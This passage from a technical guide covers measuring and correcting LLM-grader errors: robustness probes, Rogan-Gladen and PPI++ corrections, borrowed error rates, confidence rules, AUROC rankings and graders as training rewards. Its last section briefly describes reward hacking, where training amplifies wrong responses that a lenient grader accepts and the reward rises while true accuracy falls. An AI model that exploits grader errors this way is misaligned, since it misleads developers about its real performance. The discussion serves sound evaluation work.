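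| Swapped reference, matching response | Replace "Weghorst" with "Gakpo" in both | Correct | Add an explicit instruction or use a reasoning model |
| Swapped reference, original response | Replace "Weghorst" with "Gakpo" only in the reference | Incorrect | Same as above |
| Hedge | Add "I'm not certain, but" | Same verdict | State the rule on hedging, with examples |
| Padding | Add a sentence that contains no facts | Same verdict | Instruct the grader to judge only the answer |
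| Layout | Add blank lines and indentation | Same verdict | Clean up the layout before grading |
| Reworded prompt | State the same rules in other words | Same verdict | Define the verdicts more precisely |
| Origin | Compare lenient errors on the grader's own family and on others | Similar rates | Use a grader from another family |

One hundred correct and 100 incorrect responses are enough to reveal large faults. If none of 100 verdicts changes, the true rate of change is probably below 4 percent. For probes that should leave the verdict the same, the developer compares each new verdict with the grader's own verdict on the unchanged response, then compares the rate of change with the rate for exact copies. The developer counts changes from correct to incorrect separately from changes in the other direction. The whole set takes fewer than 2,000 calls and would cost about a dollar at the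 prices Feng and colleagues reported for an ordinary LLM grader.

The program should also save the grader's raw output. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate which of two responses was better, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But their program recorded a model's first verdict as a vote for the first response whenever it was unreadable, and did not save the original text, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from this default.

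## Reporting scores and making decisions when the grader errs

A developer who has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct its scores with one line of arithmetic, but the corrected score is less certain than the raw one appears.

### Correcting a raw score

Suppose that a system answers 667 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that its grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The grader accepts about 600 of the 667 correct responses and about 100 of the 333 incorrect ones. The raw score, the share of responses that the grader marks correct, is therefore 70 percent. As in the earlier comparison of two graders, it equals (1 − specificity) + *J* × accuracy, where *J* is Youden's J. Solving this equation for the accuracy gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening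 test:

accuracy = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected score is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4/0.6, or 66.7 percent. The denominator, 0.6, is *J*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for LLM graders. The table applies it to several raw scores from the same grader. The intervals assume 1,000 graded responses and human labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses.

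| Raw score | Corrected accuracy | 95% interval | Margin if grader error is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.7% | 3.1–30.2% | ±3.0 points |
| 50% | 33.3% | 21.6–45.0% | ±3.1 points |
| 60% | 50.0% | 39.7–60.3% | ±3.0 points |
| 70% | 66.7% | 57.2–76.2% | ±2.8 points |
| 80% | 83.3% | 73.8–92.8% | ±2.5 points |

The correction is small at 70 percent but large at 40 percent, because a weak system gives many wrong answers and this grader accepts three in ten of them. The raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75 percent and too low when it is above. At 75 percent, the strict and lenient errors cancel out.

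A grader that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of correct ones should give any system a raw score between 30 percent (all answers wrong) and 90 percent (all correct). If a raw score falls outside that range, correcting it for the grader's error rates gives an accuracy below 0 or above 100 percent. A score slightly outside the range may be due to chance, but one far outside it suggests that those error rates do not apply to the system being tested.

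If a published raw score comes without human labels, a reader can still estimate a range for the true accuracy by trying plausible error rates for the grader. If the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8, a raw score of 70 percent corresponds to an accuracy of 60 to 71 percent.

### How wide the interval should be

The correction combines three estimates, and each adds uncertainty. Let *r* be the raw score from *n* graded responses and *a* the corrected accuracy. The specificity comes from *m*₀ responses that people marked incorrect, and the sensitivity from *m*₁ that they marked correct. The variance of the corrected accuracy is then approximately:

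variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *a*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / *J*²

The simple 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. For a raw score of 70 percent, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00021, 0.00023 and 0.00040. Dividing their sum by *J*², which is 0.36, gives a variance of 0.0023 and a margin of 9.5 points. Treating every verdict as correct would leave only the first term, without the division by *J*², and give a margin of 2.8 points.

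Grading more responses helps little, because it reduces only the first term. Even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 8.2 points. To get the margin down to 3 points, a developer would also need about 750 human labels of each kind.

Lee and colleagues recommend a refined interval that works better in small samples. It adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each set of human labels, makes a similar adjustment to the raw score, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. In the example, the refined interval runs from 57.4 to 76.9 percent instead of 57.2 to 76.2 percent. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, using the example's error rates and sample sizes. The refined interval contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time at every level. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except near the accuracy at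 which the grader's errors cancel out.

### How to spend a labelling budget

Correct and incorrect responses are not equally worth labelling. For a weak system, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most responses are wrong. At a raw score of 40 percent, the specificity term makes up 85 percent of the variance. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best split:

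*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/*r* − 1) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity))

Because the rule needs rough error rates, they suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. With 200 labels and a raw score of 40 percent, the rule assigns 144 labels to incorrect responses and 56 to correct ones, which reduces the margin from 13.6 to 11.8 points. At a raw score of 70 percent, it assigns 85 and 115, and the margin barely changes.

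The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. Minimising the full formula for the 40 percent case gives 177 incorrect and 23 correct responses and a margin of 11.2 points, but 23 responses are very few for estimating sensitivity. A developer also can't know which responses are correct before they are labelled, and so can only aim for a split by choosing responses from stronger or weaker systems or by using the grader's verdicts. Selecting by verdict distorts the estimated error rates unless the developer weights the results to undo the selection.

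The grader may not be worth using at all, because human labels alone can give a more precise estimate. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen responses from a system that is right 66.7 percent of the time, the share they marked correct would have a margin of error of 6.5 points. The corrected grader's margin is 9.5 points, even though it uses 1,000 verdicts in addition to 200 human labels.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone, assuming that the developer can grade an unlimited number of responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4 percent for the correction to ever be more precise. When both are 90 percent, it is more precise for systems with a true accuracy between about 17 and 83 percent, and when both are 95 percent, for those between about 6 and 94 percent. Outside these ranges, human labels are more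 precise because nearly all the responses have the same label.

They then measured seven LLM graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Matching a short answer to a sound reference is usually easier than predicting a preference, so graders of factual answers should be accurate enough more often.

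### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the grader. If the labelled responses are a random sample from the system under test, they are also direct evidence of its accuracy, and prediction-powered inference uses them for both purposes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two approaches. The basic procedure has four steps:

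1. Draw a random sample of the system's responses and have people label them.
2. Run the grader on the labelled sample and on the remaining responses.
3. Subtract the human score on the sample from the grader's score on the same sample. This is the grader's average error.
4. Subtract the average error from the grader's score on the remaining responses.

Suppose the grader accepts 70 percent of 1,000 unlabelled responses and 72 percent of 200 labelled ones, while people accept 68 percent of the labelled ones. The grader's rate on the labelled responses is 4 points too high, so we subtract 4 points from 70 percent to get an estimate of 66 percent.

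A refined version, called PPI++, starts from the human score and adjusts it by a chosen fraction, λ, of the difference between the grader's two scores:

estimate = human score + λ × (grader's score on unlabelled responses − grader's score on labelled responses)

With λ = 1, this is the basic method, and with λ = 0, it is the human score alone. The best value, for *n* unlabelled and *m* labelled responses, is:

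λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × *a*(1 − *a*) × *J* / (*r*(1 − *r*))

For a system with a true accuracy of 66.7 percent and a raw score of 70 percent, λ is 0.53, and the estimate becomes 68 − 0.53 × 2, or 66.9 percent. As *J* approaches 0, so does λ, so a useless grader has no effect on the estimate. The Rogan-Gladen correction instead divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies every error.

The table compares the margins for this system, calculated with Chen and colleagues' variance formulas for 1,000 unlabelled responses and 200 chosen at random for labelling.

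| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 points | ±6.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±9.6 points | ±4.7 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±6.3 points | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 points | ±3.8 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator unless the grader is perfect. They also prove that with two possible verdicts, no other well-behaved method can improve on PPI++. Both results require the labelled responses to be a random sample.

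They tested the methods on 414 to 494 human preferences for each of three pairs of models, using a random tenth of them as labels. The graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were poor, with a *J* of 0.14 to 0.46. The average width of a 90 percent interval was 27 to 30 points for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the basic method and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. The usual interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide, so with so few labels and such weak graders, even the best method gained nothing from the graders' verdicts.

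Rogan-Gladen is the better choice when the share of correct responses differs between the labelled sample and the test. For example, a developer may label 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses to measure both error rates well. The example grader accepts 60 percent of this sample and people accept 50 percent, so the grader overestimates accuracy by 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from the test's raw score of 70 percent gives 60 percent, but the true accuracy is 66.7 percent. Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the share of correct responses. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that kept accuracy at 50 percent in the test and varied it from 25 to 75 percent in the labelled sample, where only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

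PPI++ is therefore preferable when people can label a random sample of the responses being scored, and Rogan-Gladen when the labels come from an older or deliberately balanced set. To use Rogan-Gladen this way, the developer must have reason to believe that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the labeled set as on the responses being scored.

A third option, which may help when labels are scarce, is to estimate the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this by finding the combination that best fits all the labels and verdicts, while keeping the grader's error rates within plausible ranges calculated from the human labels. This restriction introduces a small bias but makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the average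 squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. Dividing the responses into groups by the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30 percent. A 9 percent reduction in squared error makes the typical error only about 5 percent smaller, so collecting a few more labels would often help as much.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

Measuring a grader's error rates on one system and applying them to the next avoids the expense of labelling every system's responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can lead to serious errors.

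He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The questions are multiple choice, so each model's true accuracy was known. Two LLM graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the question and the model's reasoning but not its final choice, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A third of the questions formed the labelled set, and the rest formed the test set. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

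| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

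Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores ranked it below Qwen because the graders' error rates differed between the two models. Mistral Large accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct responses and only 74.6 percent of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models widened the gap, making Gemma look 22 to 33 points worse, and the true difference fell well outside the intervals.

If a grader has the same error rates on two systems, the raw difference between their scores is *J* times the true difference, so the correction divides the raw difference by *J*. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's responses, so the correction multiplied the raw difference by about 2.6. But dividing by *J* cannot show whether a difference is real or comes from the grader's errors.

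Fiedler also derives the error in one system's corrected accuracy when its error rates come from another system:

error = [*a* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *a*) × (difference in specificity)] / *J*

Here *a* is the true accuracy of the system being corrected, each difference is the system's own rate minus the borrowed rate, and *J* is calculated from the borrowed rates. Suppose the true accuracy is 77 percent, the sensitivity is 5 percentage points below the borrowed value, and the specificity is equal to the borrowed value. The corrected accuracy is then about 4 points too low if *J* is 0.9 and about 10 points too low if *J* is 0.38.

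Measuring the error rates separately removed most of the bias, but the intervals became too wide to use because the correction divides by *J*, which was only 0.09 for Mistral Large on Gemma's responses. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimates were still about 10 points too high. This is probably because PPI++ relies on the labelled third of the questions when the grader is poor, and the difference between the models may have been larger there by chance.

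Fiedler recommends measuring *J* on each system's responses before sharing any error rates. In biology, this check would have clearly warned against sharing, since the interval for the difference in *J* excluded zero with both graders. But an interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, and the two models differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points. Shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded the true difference.

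A raw difference can also be correct by coincidence. On law questions, Mistral Large gave Gemma 72.3 percent and Qwen 69.8 percent, a difference of 2.5 points, which is close to the true difference of 2.6. But the models' true accuracies were 33.4 and 30.8 percent. The difference was nearly right only because the grader inflated both scores by about 39 points.

These graders had no reference answer and had to judge reasoning, which partly explains their low *J* values. A grader with a sound reference answer usually has a much higher *J*, which reduces the magnification but does not make its error rates equal across systems. When two systems' scores are close, the developer should have people label both systems' responses to the same questions. A published comparison should state whether the scores are corrected, which system's responses people labeled, and which sources of uncertainty the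 intervals cover. It should also report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and *J* on each system.

### Choosing a confidence rule

Grading errors also affect decisions that depend on which responses are correct, not just how many. Some systems state how likely each answer is to be right, and a developer uses this confidence to decide which answers to show. Because stated confidence is often too high or too low, the developer may compare several rules for assigning confidence. One uses the stated confidence unchanged, another adjusts it to fit a set of labelled answers, and a third gives every answer the same value.

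The Brier score is the usual way to compare the rules. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label, where 1 means correct and 0 incorrect, so lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong.

To see how a grading error changes the comparison, take one answer to which two rules give the confidences *a* and *b*. With a label *y*, the difference between their scores is:

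(*a* − *y*)² − (*b* − *y*)² = *a*² − *b*² − 2*y*(*a* − *b*)

Replacing the human label *y* with a grader's score *g* changes only the last term, so the comparison shifts by:

shift = −2(*a* − *b*)(*g* − *y*)

The average shift over all the answers is exactly how much the grader changes the difference between the two Brier scores. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a system gave a correct answer with a stated confidence of 1.00, and an adjusted rule lowered that confidence to 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong because its wording differed from the reference. The shift is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1), or −0.56, in favour of the adjusted rule, even though the stated confidence was perfect under the human label.

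A grading error therefore doesn't affect the comparison between two rules when both give the answer the same confidence. When their confidences differ, strict errors always favour the rule with the lower confidence, and lenient errors always favour the rule with the higher confidence. If nearly all of a grader's errors are strict, as with exact match, they add up instead of cancelling out.

Feng and colleagues tested the practical effect in a pilot study. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, answered 300 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and stated their confidence. For each model and question set, the researchers used exact-match labels to fit the adjusted rules and choose the best rule. People then labelled answers to 90 questions that had not been used to choose the rules, and judged 141 of the answers correct or incorrect.

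The chosen rules had an average Brier score 0.239 lower than that of the stated confidence when answers were graded by exact match, but 0.103 higher (95 percent interval 0.033 to 0.166) when human labels were used. The answers and confidences were the same in both comparisons. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so it made both models look overconfident.

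A developer who showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100, but only 7.8 more wrong ones, by using the chosen rules instead of the stated confidence. At a cutoff of 0.5, the rules would have led the developer to withhold 28.4 more correct answers and 2.8 more wrong ones. At 0.9, the result was too uncertain to favour either the rules or the stated confidence.

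A repeat with 255 new questions gave a weaker result. Scored by exact match, the rule chosen with exact-match labels again did better, by 0.121. On 144 human-labelled answers, it did worse than the stated confidence by 0.017 (interval −0.031 to 0.060), which is the same direction as before but could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the 32 refusals counted as failures (0.051, interval 0.010 to 0.089). The pilot therefore shows that the labels can reverse the choice of rule, but not how often this happens.

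Better graders usually led to smaller mistakes in choosing a rule, though not always. On a larger set of the pilot's answers, all three ordinary LLM graders led to the same rule as human grading, while exact match, token F1 and containment did not. On the new questions, all three LLM graders led to a worse rule. FactForm led to the correct rule both times, but its designers had used those answers to develop it. In a later test on 998 other answers, FactForm and most of the other graders led to the same rule, which was only 0.002 worse than the best, while exact match and token F1 led to one that was 0.042 worse.

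A grader's average error is not enough to predict whether using it will lead to a wrong choice of this kind, because it also matters which answers the grader gets wrong. Scores from one LLM grader with a five-point scale led to the wrong rule for Qwen's answers to TriviaQA questions. When Feng and colleagues randomly moved the grader's errors among answers with the same human label, the wrong choice remained in only 8.2 percent of cases. Averaging several runs of the grader would not fix this problem.

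### Ranking uncertainty measures

Researchers who develop methods for estimating a model's confidence face the same problem on a larger scale, because they rank many methods with one set of labels. They often use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Even random grading errors lower the scores of the best methods the most. Suppose the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 judges a set of responses, half of which are correct. Of the responses it accepts, 75 percent are correct, and of those it rejects, 87.5 percent are incorrect. If its errors are unrelated to confidence, the amount by which each method's score exceeds 0.5 shrinks to 0.75 + 0.875 − 1, or 62.5 percent, of its true value. A perfect method falls from 1 to 0.81, a poor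 one falls from 0.60 to 0.56, and a useless one stays at 0.5.

Random errors of this kind bring the methods closer together but don't change their order. The order can reverse only if the errors are related to confidence, for example if the grader tends to reject long answers and one method also gives them low confidence. Ilia and Aziz found such reversals when they ranked seven methods across four models and three question sets. They grouped the graders into good, medium and bad by their F1 against human labels, with cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the results for two of the twelve combinations of model and question set. Each figure for a group of graders is an average.

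| Answers | Method, ranked by human labels | Human labels | Good graders | Medium graders | Bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA | Best | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| | Worst | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA | Best | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| | Worst | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

With bad graders, the worst method for Qwen appeared almost perfect and easily beat the best one. In eight of the twelve combinations, bad graders lowered the best method's AUROC, and in nine they raised the worst method's. Each combination had only 100 responses, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the pattern is consistent enough to matter. Bad graders are therefore most likely to lower the score of a new method that really is better than its rivals.

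A grader's F1 only roughly predicts how much the grader distorts a ranking, so Ilia and Aziz suggest plotting the confidence that each method gives to the responses the grader wrongly rejected or wrongly accepted. If a method gives high confidence to most of the correct responses that the grader rejected, the grader is penalising that method unfairly.

### Graders as training rewards

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a question, the grader marks each one, and training makes the accepted responses more likely. A grading error then changes the model itself, not just its reported score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors, mostly on mathematics and code. The table shows some of the error rates it collects.

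| Grader | Material | Strict errors | Lenient errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 10.4% | 0% |
| LLM grader | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model | Correct and deliberately corrupted solutions | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Weak LLM with a rubric | Medical answers | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak LLM with a rubric | Science answers | 4.4% | 19.8% |

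Programs that compare answers with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and LLM graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions such as AceMath. Rule-based programs accepted 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58 percent in general science, where answers vary more in wording. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 percent were correct.

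The effect of random errors on learning again depends on *J*. The average reward for a correct response is exactly *J* higher than for an incorrect one, and training compares each response with the others to the same question, so the model learns from this difference. In theory, the model learns more slowly as *J* falls, learns nothing when *J* is 0 and gets worse when *J* is negative. Experiments on code generation agreed with this prediction, except that lenient errors did more harm than strict ones at the same *J*. With a *J* of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were strict and 14.6 when most were lenient, compared with 20.8 without errors.

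Some models improve in training even when many rewards are randomly wrong. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, which corresponds to a *J* of 0.2. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9 percent. But training failed for Llama 3.1 8B when only 30 percent were reversed, so *J* alone does not predict the outcome. Some of the gains with Qwen models may also come from test problems they had already seen. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

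Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If a grader tends to accept a certain kind of wrong response, training rewards the model for it and can make it more common, even if such errors were rare at the start. The reward then keeps rising while true accuracy stalls or falls. Strict errors, in which the grader rejects a correct response, don't reward wrong responses, but they leave correct ones unrewarded. In one study, repairing a rule-based grader's strict errors raised the trained model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5 percent.

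A grader's accuracy before training is only a rough guide to its value as a reward. In one study, graders that were right at least 92 percent of the time improved the model, while those that were right 81 percent of the time or less made it worse. But training with xVerify gave results only 0.8 points better than training with a common rule-based program for checking mathematics, even though xVerify is far more accurate.

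The responses also change as the model learns, so a calibration set collected at the start goes out of date. Outside training, one grader without reference answers had a specificity of 0.68 on a weaker model's responses and 0.17 on a stronger model's, probably because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward. If the reward rises but the trusted measure does not, the developer should stop and read the responses the grader is accepting.
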